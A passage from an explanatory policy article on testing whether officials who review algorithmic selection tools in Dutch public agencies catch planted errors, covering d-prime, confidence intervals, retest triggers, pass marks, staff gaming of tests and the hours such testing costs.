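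Still, an agency that ignores the guidance may have trouble with the regulator. The tax authority had reported human intervention for more than three quarters of its selection tools. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cited the guidance in its reply, saying that the tax authority must assess whether this intervention was meaningful and that employees must understand at least in outline how a tool selects a case. It asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. The regulator did not prescribe a test for employees, but an agency with good test results would find it much easier to answer such a letter.

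Training in the Netherlands seems to be some way behind these recommendations. Most organisations in the study of Dutch public bodies offered online courses, and some made them compulsory. One interviewee complained that government-wide courses were always theoretical and gave front-line staff no direction. Ten organisations that used such tools answered a question about knowledge, and five of them wanted more.

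### A worked example

Suppose an official reviews 100 cases, and a tester has planted errors in 20 of them. She finds 14 of the errors (a hit rate of 70%) and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 sound cases (a false-alarm rate of 10%). The agency then updates the system and gives her a new test of the same kind. This time she finds 9 errors and again wrongly flags 8 sound cases.

The hit rate is a poor measure by itself, because an official can find every error by flagging every file. Psychologists therefore combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

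d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.524 for 70% and about −1.282 for 10%. The official's d′ on the first test is therefore 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81. On the second test her hit rate is 45%, which z converts to about −0.126, so her d′ falls to about 1.16, compared with about 0 for someone who guesses.

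Suppose she had noticed that the new version was harder to judge and had started flagging files more readily. With a d′ of 1.16, she could still have found 14 errors, but she would also have flagged about 21 sound files. A manager who counted only the errors she found would think nothing had changed.

Twenty planted errors are too few to judge one person. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with a result, and it works fairly well for small samples. Her interval is 48% to 85% on the first test and 26% to 66% on the second. When the two results are compared directly, her true hit rate might have fallen by as much as 50 percentage points or risen by 5.

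The agency can learn more by pooling its officials' results. Suppose 15 officials take both tests, with 20 planted errors in each test, and their combined hit rates are the same as hers. Each test then produces 300 answers about planted errors.

| Test takers | Hit rate before the update (95% interval) | Hit rate after the update (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One official, 20 errors | 70% (48–85%) | 45% (26–66%) |
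| 15 officials, 300 errors, answers independent | 70% (65–75%) | 45% (39–51%) |
| 15 officials, correlation of 0.1 | 70% (61–78%) | 45% (36–55%) |
| 15 officials, correlation of 0.3 | 70% (55–81%) | 45% (31–59%) |

The intervals in the second row are too narrow, because they treat 20 answers from one official as though they came from 20 different people. An official who doesn't know that the model misjudges seasonal workers will probably miss all four planted errors of that kind, and her fourth miss adds little to what the agency learned from the first. To adjust for this, statisticians estimate the correlation between one person's answers and divide the number of answers by 1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 300 answers give about as much information as 103 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they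 give about as much as 45, and the two intervals overlap again.

For the same reason, the agency gains more from testing more people than from giving each person more cases. At a correlation of 0.1, testing 30 officials with 10 planted errors each would be equivalent to getting about 158 independent answers. The agency should also draw the errors from a large pool. If all 15 officials see the same 20 errors and the set used in the second test happens to be harder, the whole team will seem to have got worse.

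Because the same people take both tests, the agency can also count how many did worse the second time. If 13 of the 15 did, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the tests were equally hard and ability had not changed.

### When to test again

An agency should retest officials when an update changes enough of the files they will see. The invented agency's retraining affected only 4% of all claimants, but almost half of the people on the new fraud list had not been on the old one. A trigger based on all claimants might miss that change. The agency could instead run a fixed set of reference files through each new version and retest officials if more than, say, 10% of the flags are new. Running the same files every month could also reveal an update that a supplier hadn't announced.

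A change in the law, a jump in successful appeals or the arrival of many new staff would also be a good reason to retest, even if the software had not changed. An agency should also set a maximum interval between tests. An interviewee in the Dutch study said that a three-year cycle of impact assessments and security checks was too long for such tools.

### Setting a pass mark

The right pass mark depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose every flag leads to an override. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the official in the example corrects more errors than she adds only if the system is wrong in more than 12.5% of cases. With her later hit rate of 45%, that threshold rises to about 18%. She could therefore improve a poor system's decisions but make a good system's decisions worse. If a flag only sends the file to a second reviewer, a false alarm mainly takes up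 time, and the agency can accept a lower mark.

Since managers have an incentive to make the test easy, an audit office or regulator could set the pass mark and check the test files. The agency's data protection officer, who has some independence from management, could also help, but may need a statistician's support. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation thought these officers could help supervise human intervention internally. Caseworkers should suggest errors to plant, because they see the system's mistakes most often, but they should not know which ones the tester chooses.

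### What should follow a failure

If most of a team fails, the agency should look first for a common cause, such as a confusing screen, too little time per file or an update that nobody explained. The EDPS recommends analysing the root causes of failures instead of looking for scapegoats. Until the officials pass, the agency shouldn't count their review as a safeguard. It could add a second reviewer, return to the previous version or pause the system.

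If one official does badly while her colleagues do well, the agency should give her more cases before concluding anything, because a single test with 20 errors has a wide margin of error. She may need coaching or a different job, but the agency should not discipline her on the basis of that one test.

### Gaming and labour relations

Staff can pass a test without understanding the system. They can warn each other about planted files or learn to recognise invented claimants, though this is harder if the agency draws the planted errors from a large pool. They can also flag far more files than usual during a test, but d′ takes account of this. Managers can cheat too, for example by sending only their best officials.

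Officials are more likely to cheat if they fear the results. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm openly, though an agency may be able to prevent this through the way it conducts and explains the monitoring. It says agencies should not punish officials for a mistaken override, but should still be able to judge the quality of their work. An agency could reconcile these aims by agreeing with the union in advance that managers see only the team's results and that each official sees her own. Staff should also know that the agency plants errors, even if they don't know where. Covert tests would probably reduce the trust that officials need in order to report real faults.

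### The cost in hours

At eight minutes a file, 100 test cases take one official more than 13 hours and a team of 15 about 200 hours in total. Preparing 300 planted errors at 20 minutes each would add 100 hours of a specialist's time. Two such tests a year would take 600 hours, roughly a third of one full-time job. An agency that handles 10,000 claims can spare that time, but testing after every quarterly update would double the hours.

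Mixing the planted files into ordinary work takes less staff time, because officials would have had to review the other 80 files anyway. Only the 20 planted files add to the team's reviewing, and they take 40 hours. A specialist must still re-examine the real files that officials flag, to identify false alarms. If officials flag 120 real files and each takes 20 minutes to re-examine, the test takes 180 hours in total, including preparation, instead of 300.

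Small offices are harder to test because they have few staff. A test that gave three officials 20 planted errors each could barely detect a fall from 70% to 45% in the share they caught, even if all their answers were independent. A village could instead share a test with neighbours that use the same product, and its contract could require the supplier to help prepare the files.
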